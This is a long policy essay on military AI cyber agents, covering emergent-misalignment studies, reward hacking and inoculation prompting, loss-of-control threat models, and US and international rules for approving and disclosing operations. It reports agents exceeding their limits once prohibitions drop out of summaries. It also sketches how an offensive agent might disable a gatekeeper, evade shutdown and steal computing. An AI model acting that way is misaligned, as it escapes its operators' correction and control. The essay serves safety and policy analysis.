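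Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code as before, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned. The researchers reasoned that a helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a teacher who asks for it, whereas only a malicious one would slip it to someone who wants a working program. Later work supports the idea that the model learns something about its own character. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a study that found features inside a model corresponding to a "misaligned persona" and showed that these features control the broad misalignment.

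The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the usual figure of 20 percent misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a similar spread in a setting much closer to how companies train their models. It began with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The researchers substantially reduced the spread by telling the model during training that such cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. In another experiment, which Schreiber and Goldstein cite, this method cut misaligned answers from about 20 percent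 to about 3 percent.

This is fairly reassuring for military training. An agent that learns to break into an enemy's server is following orders, not deceiving the person it works for. Its training data would be more like the dataset in which a teacher requests insecure code than the one in which the assistant betrays a programmer.

Dubiński and colleagues found that models that seemed fine on ordinary questions could give misaligned answers when the same questions included a cue that resembled the training examples, such as an instruction to answer in the form of code. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

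| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

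The last row is the most relevant to an army. Permission had removed the misalignment from ordinary conversations, but the misalignment returned when a question came with a note that the request was for a class and for legitimate purposes only. The result does not hold for every model, since GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time with that note. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness, and in some tests even an instruction with the opposite meaning to the original brought the bad behavior back.

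An agent trained on authorized attacks might therefore pass every test that looks like office work but misbehave when its instructions look like a mission. If the army also used the model to defend its own network, that network's logs and administrator's tools could provide the same cues. This is a guess, because no published experiment seems to have trained a model on authorized hacking and then looked for misalignment elsewhere. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by training copies of a model on the same attacks, with and without a statement of authority, and then giving each copy ordinary administrative work that contains a few cues from a mission.

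The effect is also less common than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, using two random starting points for each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of what the model had learned.

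A military developer could do the same, but perhaps less successfully. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on bad medical advice, the skill and the misalignment were harder to separate, apparently because harmful advice is closer in meaning to general misbehavior than insecure code is. Breaking into computers and hiding there is probably closer still. Large models, which an army would want, were also the most susceptible.

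Most of these experiments measured what models said rather than what they did, and a model that says it would like to rule the world may never act on it. Training for offensive missions could plausibly produce an agent that seeks power in other settings, but nobody has shown this, and developers have some ways to reduce the risk.

### How operators could lose control

*SysAdmin* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside set limits and people cannot reliably correct them or shut them down. Loss of control requires a system that is both able and inclined to escape control. An offensive agent has much of the ability by design. The inclination need not resemble a wish for freedom. AI companies learned this in 2026, when agents that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls misaligned tried to hack government websites and other companies.

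In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a report, which Just Security discusses, on what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. Such an agent could run a campaign against a well-defended network for weeks or months without people, at the level of about ten experienced hackers. The institute expects these agents to rely on five core tactics:

- establishing and maintaining infrastructure
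- coordination, command and control
- acquiring computing power and money
- evading detection and shutdown
- adapting and improving their own capabilities

Bostrom's list also includes acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown and becoming more capable. An agent could need to do these things for its mission, or to carry on without its operators.

The institute roughly estimates that such agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It extrapolated from the length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For software engineering in late 2025, that length was 6 hours and 34 minutes, and it was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach a month of work, or 192 hours, after 4.9 doublings, in late 2028. For hacking tasks, the starting point was 1 hour and 20 minutes and the doubling time was eight months,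 which gives spring 2030.

The institute itself calls this a naive extrapolation. The projected date may well be too late, because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do far better at whole operations than those of 2025. But succeeding half the time is a low standard for an attack that may get only one chance. If the agent had to succeed 80 percent of the time, the projection would start from software engineering tasks of only 55 minutes. At the same pace, the agent would reach a month of work in mid-2030, about 20 months later than at 50 percent.

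The institute considers loss of control unlikely with the first such agents. A runaway agent would need to pay for its own computing or steal it, keep pursuing the same goal as it adapted, and resist its former operators, who know it better than anyone. Even if some agents managed this, the institute thinks steady pressure from the authorities might keep their numbers down, as it does with cybercriminals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concluded in August that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, although evidence of worrying abilities was growing. It took that judgment from the International AI Safety Report, but newer models had already made that report's finding about long cyberattacks out of date.

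### The cost of independence

Computing power is the most practical obstacle. If an agent needs eight specialized processors and each rents for $2 an hour, running them continuously would cost about $140,000 a year. The agent would have to find that money without anyone noticing the bills.

This is a good reason to doubt that a runaway agent would last for years. But an offensive agent is built to use other people's computers without permission, so it could steal the computing power it needs more easily than most software could. If it broke into a company that rents out processors, it might run there until somebody checked the accounts. Smaller models would also make it easier to find somewhere to run, since more of the machines it found could run them.

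A destructive agent that escaped would be a disaster even if it ran out of computing power within hours. NotPetya ran on the computers it infected and did its damage within minutes.

### Loyal operators and narrow orders

Another objection is that soldiers and intelligence officers have broken into foreign networks for decades, and hardly any of them have turned on their own side. As in Thorstad's bank example, their other values kept the job within limits.

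AI models may have something similar. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving people tumors to speed up the research. A model's stated refusal is weaker evidence than its actions, however. An army also has a motive to weaken such refusals, because an agent that declines to attack is useless to it. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defense ministry that trained a model to refuse less often could end up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. Cyber Command's plan to try a different model when one refuses a task would avoid such training, but it would tend to select the models that refuse least often.

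The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks because armies investigate recruits for months, divide secrets among them and prosecute those who break the rules. Even so, Edward Snowden took documents from the NSA. A disloyal operator usually works among many loyal ones, who may notice. But if a model has a hidden fault, every copy has it, including any the army uses to check the others' work.

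Commanders can also give an agent narrow orders, which worked well with older hacking tools. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) explains that people could list everything such a tool might do, and that its settings limited which machines it could affect. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list everything it might do beforehand.

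An agent can also lose track of its orders. During long tasks, it has to summarize its earlier instructions and notes to make room for new ones, and the summary can leave out a prohibition. In experiments reported in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents rarely exceeded their limits when they had only lost the prohibitions or only had an unsafe action available. They did so consistently, across different models and kinds of work, when both conditions held. Restoring the original prohibitions eliminated the failures.

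Removing the dangerous tools would also solve the problem for an office assistant, but an offensive agent needs them to do its job, so its safety depends on the prohibitions. Suppose it starts a three-week mission with orders to disable one server and stay out of a hospital's network. By the second week, its notes may still name the server but no longer mention the hospital. The simplest protection is ordinary software that repeats the full list of prohibitions to the agent before every step, which takes almost no extra computing.

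Repeating a rule does not force an agent to follow it. To enforce the rule, the army needs a separate gatekeeper program, like the one HACCS agents would have needed. This works well if the model runs on the army's own servers and every command has to pass through them. In an air-gapped network, the gatekeeper would have to run on a computer that the agent has taken over, where the agent may have administrator privileges. The agent's job there includes switching off software that gets in its way, and it could use the same methods on the gatekeeper if it treated it as another security program.

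Narrow orders therefore protect well while operators are in contact with the agent, but much less when they are not. Just Security recommends a narrow set of targets and real-time monitoring for the companies that may soon carry out cyber operations for the US government. Real-time monitoring would rule out agents that work out of contact.

### Nuclear escalation

The most serious scenario in the institute's report is an accident during a crisis, which could happen without a runaway or misaligned agent. The institute thinks states would still avoid deliberately turning a cyberattack into a nuclear war. No government treated NotPetya as a reason for war, despite the billions it cost.

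Nuclear and conventional forces share some satellites and communication networks. Suppose that one nuclear power sends an agent to disable another's air defense radars, and the agent moves from the radar network into a system that also carries warnings of a missile attack. If the other side detects the intruder, it cannot tell whether the agent got there by mistake or was sent to disable its warning system before a first strike. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and leaders who fear such a strike may have to decide within that time whether to launch their own weapons before they lose them. The agent's operators may not know where it is, and any explanation they give may come too late or not be believed.

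A human hacker could make the same mistake, but the institute gives two reasons why agents would make it more likely: they lower the cost of attacking military systems, so states would attack more often, and their failures are harder to predict. The increase in attacks alone could raise the risk substantially. If one operation in 2,000 accidentally reached a nuclear system, a state that carried out 20 a year would have a 1 percent chance of an accident each year. With 2,000 a year, the chance would be 63 percent. Most such accidents would not start a war, but if one happened during a war, the two governments would have much less reason to give each other the benefit of the doubt.

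Old equipment currently provides some protection. Senior American commanders have called the cyber threat to their nuclear command systems "fairly minimal", partly because many of those systems have few connections to other systems. The United States is now modernizing them, and commanders want the new ones to share data more quickly with conventional forces, which would give an AI agent more ways to get into them.

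## The rules for approving cyber operations, and why delegation is hard to see

American presidents have set most of the rules for offensive cyber operations in classified documents, which the public knows mainly through a leak, a few statutes and officials' speeches. The known rules specify who may approve an operation but contain very little about how much of it software may carry out alone.

### Who approves an American operation

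President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in October 2012, and Edward Snowden's leaks made it public the next year. It required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. In an emergency, the defense secretary could act without waiting for the president. The directive sorted operations by purpose and likely effects. It had no separate rule for software that chooses its own steps, so an AI agent would have needed the same approval as a team of hackers with the same target.

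In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with a looser one, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Its text is still classified, and Congress had to pass a law in 2019 before its defense committees could read it. Ney, the Pentagon lawyer, said in 2020 that the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations. Approval could then move from the White House to the Pentagon, which should be faster than under the older directive, when approving Operation Glowing Symphony took months. Ney described delegation to people, and nobody outside the government can tell whether NSPM-13 mentions autonomy.

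The statutes mostly concern notifying Congress. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation", which broadly means a risky one against a country or group that American forces are not already openly fighting. A separate provision requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon. In an open war, the first requirement mostly stops applying, but the second still does. Neither requires the Pentagon to report whether a person approved the individual steps, so if an AI agent attacked 500 machines under one order, a single notice could cover all the attacks without mentioning that an agent carried them out.

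The cyber strategy that the White House released on March 6, 2026, was the first of these public documents to promote AI agents. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* quotes the strategy's pledge to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both network defense and "disruption". The strategy sets a direction but gives nobody authority to approve an operation.

A broader memorandum on military and intelligence AI followed on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is controllable, meaning that people can monitor what it does and "take corrective action as needed". An agent in an air-gapped network would seem to fall short of this requirement, though the Pentagon could argue that strict limits before launch and an inspection afterwards are enough. A classified annex, due within 90 days,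 may settle the question out of public view.

The August 2026 memorandum on private companies goes furthest in widening who may act. It covers surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans or American interests. According to Just Security, officials are to assume that companies may act against such a group unless American intelligence agencies clearly show that it is connected to a foreign government. This default is risky because states such as China and Russia often work through groups whose government ties are hard to prove. The memorandum forbids operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The companies work under federal control, but there is no public rule on whether an official must approve each operation or only the company and its list of targets. If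 a company uses an AI agent, an official might approve the company, the company might approve the mission, and the agent would make the remaining decisions.

### The exemption for cyberspace

The Pentagon's public rule on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. But its first exemption is for "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The original version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had a similar exemption.

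When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for it, said that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). That explanation was reasonable when most cyber tools did what an operator typed, but it is weaker now that the Army wants agents that find their own way through a network, and no public cyber policy contains a review comparable to the directive's.

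The table compares an armed drone that selects its own targets with an offensive cyber agent.

| Requirement | Armed drone | Cyber agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | None under the directive |
| Approval before use in the field | The vice chairman and two under secretaries again, one of them different | None under the directive |
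| Limits | Must finish within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator | Whatever the mission order contains |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | No public standard |
| A substantial change to its algorithms or targets | Both approvals again | None under the directive |
| Legal review | Required | Required if it counts as a weapon |

The deputy defense secretary can waive the drone's review in cases of urgent military need. The review also does not apply to supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles with people inside by attacking incoming equipment, when enemy attacks are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. The Pentagon therefore accepts the argument from speed for physical weapons, but only when they are used for defense, target objects rather than people, and have an operator who can step in. The Slammer case supports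 autonomy on networks within similar limits.

Deleting the cyber exemption might not send many agents to the senior officials for review, because another exception covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A lawyer could argue that this exception covers an agent that shuts down servers. The agent would still have to meet the rules on testing and limits. For an agent that works out of contact, the most important of these is probably the requirement to stop or ask for instructions when it can't complete an attack as its commander intended.

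NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defense secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Some proposals would make the directive cover more software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, for example, argues that the software that picks targets should count as a weapon system itself, alongside the drone that strikes them. The directive would still not cover a hacking agent unless the cyber exemption also changed.

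The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, recalls that American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague. Officials and scholars sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) says the directive mandates human involvement in every operational use of AI-based systems. The directive has never applied to cyber agents, and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not bind the CIA either.

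### International law and talks between governments

No treaty specifically covers autonomous cyber capabilities. Most governments accept that existing international law applies to cyber operations. Under that law, whether an operation is legal depends mainly on its effects and on what commanders knew. A state is responsible for what its forces do with software, and for what companies do on its instructions, whether or not a person chose each step.

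In war, the strictest rules apply to "attacks". Commanders must aim attacks only at military targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and call an attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. Lawyers disagree about whether disabling a computer without physically damaging anything is an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, thinks it can be, while some governments say an attack must cause physical damage or injury. Under those governments' definition, an agent that locked a railway out of its accounts for two days would not have attacked the railway, and the agent's commander would only have a more general duty to take care to spare civilians.

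The duty to call off an attack is especially hard to apply to an agent out of contact. If the agent learns that a server also runs a hospital, its commander won't know and can't stop the attack. The law was written for people who make decisions as events unfold, a point Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) makes about autonomous weapons in general in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. A court would probably have to judge the decision to launch, asking whether the commander could reasonably have expected the agent to recognize a hospital and stop. Rules that make the agent do nothing when in doubt would help the commander's case.

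The UN talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on machines that apply physical force. They take place under a convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and began after its members agreed in 2013 to study lethal autonomous weapons. More than a decade later, governments still disagreed about how to define these weapons. They were due to meet in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, to consider what Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, describes as the possible basis of a future agreement. A treaty on lethal weapons would not cover most cyber agents, because they do not kill anyone directly. Separate UN talks on cyber security have produced voluntary norms, including one against damaging critical infrastructure, but these concern what states do to each other's networks and do not distinguish between actions by people and by AI.

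The statements after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 were broader. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

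Taken literally, Bessent's wording covers cyber operations, since a decision to disable an enemy's radar is military whether the weapon is a missile or a program. But it would allow nearly everything the Army has planned, because a commander who signs one order for a month-long mission has been "involved". So had the people who approved a few steps in each intrusion of the 2025 espionage campaign. Spy agencies and private companies could also argue that their decisions are not military. Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower but much clearer agreement in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

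### Why delegation may come earlier than with physical weapons

Defenders stopped approving every cyber security action long ago. Spam filters and antivirus programs act by themselves millions of times a day, and few people would want to approve every blocked email. An agent that also disables accounts looks like a small addition to these tools. Annett and Giordano describe how, as AI systems take on more, the person who made the decisions becomes a supervisor, and then someone whose influence lies mainly in how others designed and authorized the system. In a network, this can happen without anyone clearly deciding to hand over control.

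Cyber effects also seem less serious. The Cipher Brief argues that delegation is easier to discuss in cyber operations because they do not directly endanger lives on the same scale as physical strikes, and that competition is already forcing decisions there that could be put off in the debate about lethal weapons. A mistake with one computer is much less serious than a mistake with one missile, but an agent can repeat its mistake many thousands of times. Suppose that wrongly disabling a computer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, because a few computers support ambulances or operating rooms, and that a mistaken drone strike kills one person half the time. An agent that wrongly disabled 50,000 computers would cause as many expected deaths as the strike. These numbers are invented, but NotPetya spread on about that scale and also hit hospitals.

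Many effects are also harder to reverse than they look. For example, withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update did not repair the computers it had crashed. An army that disables a railway's server can switch it back on later, but it can't recover medicine that spoiled on a stopped train.

Cyber operators are also in short supply. Just Security cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations became much cruder within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine as the attackers used up what they had prepared. Agents would let the same few operators run more missions. The Cipher Brief quotes the researcher Sean Heelan, who says that a capable state's supply of exploits is now limited by how much AI use it can pay for, rather than by how many hackers it can recruit.

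Finally, an army can add autonomy to software it already has. An administrator might change a setting from "ask first" to "act and report", or lower the confidence an agent needs before it isolates a machine. A new model might turn a tool that suggested commands into one that can finish a mission. These changes are hard to notice because they don't require a factory, a new budget line or a delivery. If the software flew an armed drone, the senior officials would have to approve it again after a substantial change of this kind.

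### Evidence that physical weapons came first

Physical weapons have already killed people in war without human approval of each target, while there is no public evidence that the US Army has used an ECHOTRIBBLE agent. The US Navy has had a gun that can fire at incoming missiles automatically since 1980, and Israel has long sold the Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them without human approval. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes an attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years ago, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers, probably the first such deaths. Drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area that operators select, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." In July 2026, machines of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

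The same pressures also apply to drones. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and a pilot for every drone is expensive. The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, and the command should be ready for its first operations by October 1, 2027. Software updates can make drones more autonomous, just as they can hacking tools, even if the directive then requires another review.

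Commanders also have reason to keep people in charge of offensive cyber operations especially, because a careless agent can reveal an exploit that the army meant to use against many targets, whereas a drone crash usually destroys only one drone. If a human team has a 1 percent chance of exposing an exploit with each use, the exploit will last for 100 uses on average. If an agent's chance is 5 percent, it will last for 20. The owner of a rare exploit that opens the way into an enemy's air defenses would probably not trust an agent with it. This reason weakens as AI makes exploits easier to find, and it hardly applies to old flaws that a target has failed to patch.

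Delegation has therefore come first in cyber operations only in some senses. The Harpy decides only whether a signal comes from an enemy radar, and it destroys itself when it acts. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude chose what to try next for hours at a time. Cyber agents are ahead in the range of decisions they can make, and defensive agents are ahead in daily use on military networks. For offensive missions, secrecy about tools discourages commanders from delegating while a shortage of operators encourages it, and it is unclear which pressure will last longer.

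### Why it is harder to see

Governments show off new aircraft and missiles partly to frighten their enemies, but they rarely disclose a way into an enemy's network, because the enemy would close it. The public learned from documents the Army had circulated to contractors that ECHOTRIBBLE was mainly offensive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon will send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and consult Congress about the command's powers.

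A cyber operation leaves no wreckage for investigators to examine, and an agent can delete itself. Victims may mistake the operation for an ordinary fault, as Stuxnet's makers intended. If investigators find the intrusion, they may need months to identify the state responsible. Even then, they see commands and files, and a command looks the same whether a person typed it, a person approved it or an agent chose it alone.

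A pace of several commands a second for hours points to software, because no person types that fast for that long. But speed can't show what people approved. An operator who agreed to a list of 1,000 targets in the morning and an operator who told an agent to find its own targets could produce the same traffic that afternoon. Pauses are also ambiguous. An agent that stops for ten minutes before it uses an exploit may be waiting for a commander's approval or for an employee to log in.

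### What companies and wreckage reveal

Private companies often expose state cyber operations, but code and traffic alone seldom reveal who approved what. Symantec analyzed Stuxnet, ESET found Industroyer2's target list, and Black Lotus Labs tracked Volt Typhoon's relays. Such work is the best evidence against the claim that cyber delegation is invisible, and outsiders have sometimes learned more about these operations than they know about many air strikes. In the few cases that did show how people and AI divided the work, the companies had a different kind of access. Anthropic could see how attackers used its own service, and Dream said it had recovered attackers' entire workspace.

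If companies exposed one in five of a state's operations and got the attackers' own records for one in ten of those, they would have direct evidence of how much the state had delegated in only 2 percent of its operations. These would also be a poor sample, since most would come from attackers who were careless or used a commercial model. If an American agency runs a model on a classified network, the public can't expect the model's maker to publish what the agency did. Western security companies also have less reason to expose their own governments' operations.

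Delegation can be hard to see in physical weapons too. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The department was still "largely unforthcoming" by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In 2021 a UN panel reported on Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that could attack without a link to their operators. Remains identified the model but could not show whether a person had chosen its targets. The evidence about the swarm near Bakhmut comes partly from a man who makes such drones.

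Delegation is therefore harder to see in cyber operations than in drone strikes, mainly because outsiders may not know that an operation happened. A drone strike leaves bodies and a crater, so journalists and investigators know to ask about it, even if they never learn how the drone selected its target. Delegation inside a defender's own network is even harder to notice, because only the staff whose accounts stop working have any reason to complain.

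### What disclosure could show

A government could publish much about delegation without naming a target or a tool. The United States already does this for drones through Directive 3000.09. A similar public rule for cyber agents could specify whether an agent may cause damage while it is out of contact, who must approve that, and when the authority expires. This would define what Cyber Command means when it promises never to "unleash" a tool with a human out of the loop. The rule could also cover the consent of neutral owners, which DARPA left to others when it planned HACCS, and automatic retaliation of the kind Snowden attributed to MonsterMind.

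Publishing the rule would help an enemy slightly, because defenders who knew that American implants did nothing without a signal would know that they could safely cut the link. The Pentagon could share that detail only with the congressional committees, though defenders in a war are likely to cut suspicious links anyway.

Published figures would also help. General Paul Nakasone, then the head of Cyber Command, told senators in 2021 that the command had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election, so such counts can be made public. Useful figures would include how many consequential actions the agents took for each human approval, how long reviewers spent on each request, and how often they refused. A count of missions with "a human in the loop" would mean little, because officials use the phrase so loosely. If reviewers approved 2,000 requests and refused none,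 either the requests were all sound or the reviewers weren't reading them carefully.

Congress could see more than the public. For the companies covered by the August memorandum, Just Security proposes logs that nobody can alter, a senior official's certification of each AI system, and notice to several congressional committees when an operation goes beyond its limits. It separately suggests requiring approval at the top of the executive branch and a written risk assessment for high-risk operations with the most capable agents. The existing 48-hour notices could give Congress much of this information if it added a few questions, such as whether the agent was ever out of contact or entered a network that nobody had approved. The Army would have to build agents that keep records to be able to answer these questions.

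Disclosure would do much less to reassure another country. China and the United States can't check each other's logs. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government can copy an agent in minutes or change its settings the day after they leave. A state could still make a promise whose violation others could notice, such as the one Just Security recommends, never to send agents into systems that control nuclear weapons. If the other side found an agent there, it would know that the promise had failed, even if it never learned whether a person had sent the agent or the agent had entered on its own.
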